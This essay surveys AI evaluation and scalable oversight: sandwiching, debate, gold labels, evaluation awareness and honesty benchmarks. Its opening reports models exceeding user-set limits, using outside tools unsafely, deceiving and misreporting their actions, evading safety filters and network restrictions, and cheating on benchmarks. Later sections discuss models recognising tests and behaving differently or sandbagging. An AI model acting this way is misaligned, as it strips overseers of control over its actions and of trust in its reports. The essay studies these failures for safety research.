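Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up partway, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

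OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and having it push through obstacles. The same tendency to finish the task whatever happens could explain both faults and the improvement. A benchmark that checks only whether the task got done would reward that tendency. METR found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol's runs looked far more impressive when cheating counted as success.

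OpenAI hasn't published the test results, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was. The case also doesn't show that more capable models always behave worse. OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and stayed within its authorised scope more reliably. Claude Opus 5 is stronger than Opus 4.8 in every area, and Anthropic says it is the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour.

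Even these favourable comparisons depend on the test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The two findings can both be true, since a model can respect boundaries more often than another in some situations and less often in others. Predicting how a model will behave therefore requires tests of that behaviour, preferably more than one.

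Some bad behaviour is also too rare to show up in an ordinary test. During internal use at Anthropic, monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or occasionally to reach a service illegitimately, to finish the user's task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. At that rate, a test with 500 responses would have at least a 95% chance of containing no such attempt.

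### Supervising work that the supervisor can't check

People will increasingly ask models questions that they can't answer themselves, and some of these will have no gold label. Researchers therefore study ways for people to supervise a model that knows more than they do. To test a method, researchers need questions with known answers.

Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and called it sandwiching. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people, the non-experts, and less capable than another, the experts. The non-experts have to get good answers from the model without the experts' help. Researchers then compare those answers with the experts' own to see how well the non-experts did. If the method works, researchers have some reason to try it on questions that are too hard for the experts as well.

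Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early version in 2022 for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered hard multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about QuALITY passages they had too little time to read. They could discuss each question with a language model that was often wrong. They did substantially better with its help than without it, and better than the model alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

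Bean and colleagues ran a medical experiment with much the same structure, but people using a model did far worse than the model alone at naming relevant conditions. The exam takers had a short list of options to ask about, while people describing symptoms had to work out which facts mattered. One successful sandwiching experiment therefore doesn't show that non-experts can supervise a model in general.

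Debate gives the non-expert more help. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a judge less expert than the model picks the winner. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when the opponent has an incentive to point out errors.

In the best-known experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on QuALITY questions with two possible answers. Only the debaters had read the passage, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in Wen and colleagues' reading test,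 where nobody argued for the other side.

Other results on QuALITY are more mixed. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer the questions. In 2023, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters, and judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, but training a single adviser to persuade did not.

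The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried debate on other tasks besides reading tests in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task they tried when the adviser's side was assigned at random. But it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only on tasks where the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results were mixed on mathematics and other tasks without a hidden text.

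That limits what we can conclude from the 88%. A genuine quotation from a short story gives a judge reliable evidence, but a judge choosing between two treatment plans for a rare disease may have no comparable passage and may lack the training to follow the argument.

### From marked questions to unmarked ones

A model's score on questions with answer keys indicates how well it will do on other questions only if it makes similar errors on both. Bowman and colleagues' experiment gives some support for that assumption, because the gain appeared on both exam questions and long passages. But questions with answer keys are a selected group, because somebody managed to answer them. Leading models can solve most of the main FrontierMath problems but hardly any of the open Erdős conjectures.

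A proof checker can verify a proposed proof of an unsolved conjecture. In fields without such a checker, people or models that can't find the right answer may also fail to notice a wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found, for example, that model judges were much less reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A test limited to questions the judges could answer would have hidden this.

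The model's incentives in testing also have to resemble those in use. MASK holds the fact constant and changes only the reason to misstate it. In early 2025, this made every model in the main comparison contradict itself on at least a quarter of the items. The newer scores suggest that developers can make models much more resistant to this kind of pressure, but the pressures in use may be different. A model trained to keep customers might slant its advice over months of conversation, which no single prompt reproduces. Debate has a related weakness. It relies on opponents who gain by exposing each other, but two copies of one model may share a misconception that neither will challenge.

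Finally, the model mustn't act differently when it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often make this distinction, even when it doesn't say so. Counting how often a model mentions being tested will therefore understate its awareness.

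Recognising that a mathematics problem is a test doesn't give a model the answer, although the model could deliberately do badly. But recognising a test of honesty may be enough to pass it. If a model would lie in 20% of real cases but in only 2% of the cases it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of tests, the measured lying rate would be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, less than a third of the true rate.

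A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and thezvi agrees with Anthropic that awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much. MASK uses human-written prompts and avoids giveaways such as "ABC Company" to try to reduce the risk that models recognise the test. A better safeguard is to compare test results with a sample of real use, as Anthropic's internal monitoring allows. Monitoring can miss things too, but a model that behaved well only in tests would have to get past both the tests and the monitoring to go undetected.

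### When gold labels become the reward

If preference training rewards persuasive mistakes, one remedy is to reward correct answers instead. OpenAI already uses correctness as one signal, and training on the gold labels did raise correctness in Wen and colleagues' control runs. But once developers train a model to match a set of labels, its score against them is no longer an independent check on the labels.

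The most obvious mistake is testing the model on the questions it was trained on, since it may just have memorised the answers, as with contaminated test sets. Fresh questions solve that problem, but they don't correct errors that affect the whole labelling process.

A hypothetical test has 1,000 medical questions, all labelled according to a guideline that is wrong about one drug. That drug comes up in 100 of the questions. The table compares a model before and after training on other questions labelled according to the same guideline.

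| Invented example | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the label is right (900 questions) | 720 | 855 |
| Right answers where the label is wrong (100 questions) | 70 | 5 |
| Answers that repeat a wrong label | 20 | 90 |
| Measured accuracy | 74% | 94.5% |
| True accuracy | 79% | 86% |

The model has improved by 7 points, not the 20.5 measured by the test. On the drug itself, it has gone from usually right to nearly always wrong. None of the 1,000 test questions appeared in training, so a check for memorised answers would find none.

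The remedy is to keep some evidence from another source out of training, such as a later trial of the drug or the judgments of experts who work from the original research. Finding loopholes in the grading also takes separate evidence. If a program is rewarded for passing tests, somebody has to run different tests or read the code.

Honesty scores have the same problem. A developer who rewarded a high MASK score could get one by teaching the model to evade the questions or recognise their style. Scale Labs keeps its 500 questions private so that developers can't train on them directly, but a model could still evade them or recognise their style. The rise from 73% to 96% may well reflect more honest models, but an increase in plain, truthful statements under new kinds of pressure would be better evidence.

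### Accuracy as a minimum

Some researchers would go further and stop treating people's preferences as the main aim of training. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they want accurate answers but reward the ones that feel right. Many people share misconceptions, for example about how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so collecting more ratings won't correct these errors.

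One proposal sets a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. A model should be as competent as possible at solving the user's actual problem while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would test accuracy with forecasts and by checking the model's calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should turn out to be true.

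Forecasting scores can penalise overconfidence that a right-or-wrong mark would miss. The Brier score, a common one, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. If a model's evidence supports a probability of 70% and it says so, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

If the model claims 95%, the expected score worsens to 0.27. A test that only marked the answer right or wrong would give both claims the same score. The method needs an event that eventually happens or doesn't, so it can't score a claim nobody will ever verify.

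Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint because, if it only earned points, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Outcomes are attractive gold labels, but a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients take it more faithfully. The patients would do better, and the lie would raise the model's score. Under the constraint, the model has to persuade patients with true statements or get a worse result.

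Facts alone leave much professional advice undecided. Suppose an operation offers a good chance of living longer but carries a 10% risk of losing the use of a hand. Two patients may agree on all the facts, yet one may accept the risk while the other, a violinist, refuses it. Lawyers advising on a settlement face the same problem, as do the physicians who write criteria for HealthBench.

Kazeev and Phan accept much of this. They note that someone could judge educational advice by later earnings, by independence or by its effect on civic life. In their scheme, the user's goal determines which measure to use, and where people dispute the goal, the choice is a legitimate trade-off between values. That works for a user who has a goal and can state it, but many people who ask a doctor or lawyer what to do are partly asking what they should care about.

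A factual minimum is still worth having in such cases. It rules out telling the violinist that the operation is safe, even if she wants to hear that. How it applies to the order and emphasis of true statements is much less clear. Kazeev and Phan allow a model the same latitude as an honest clinician in framing and staging information, but forbid it to be "strategically incomplete". A reply that opens with the extra years and mentions the hand in its last line might or might not break that rule. Every statement in it could match its gold label, so the score wouldn't help to decide.
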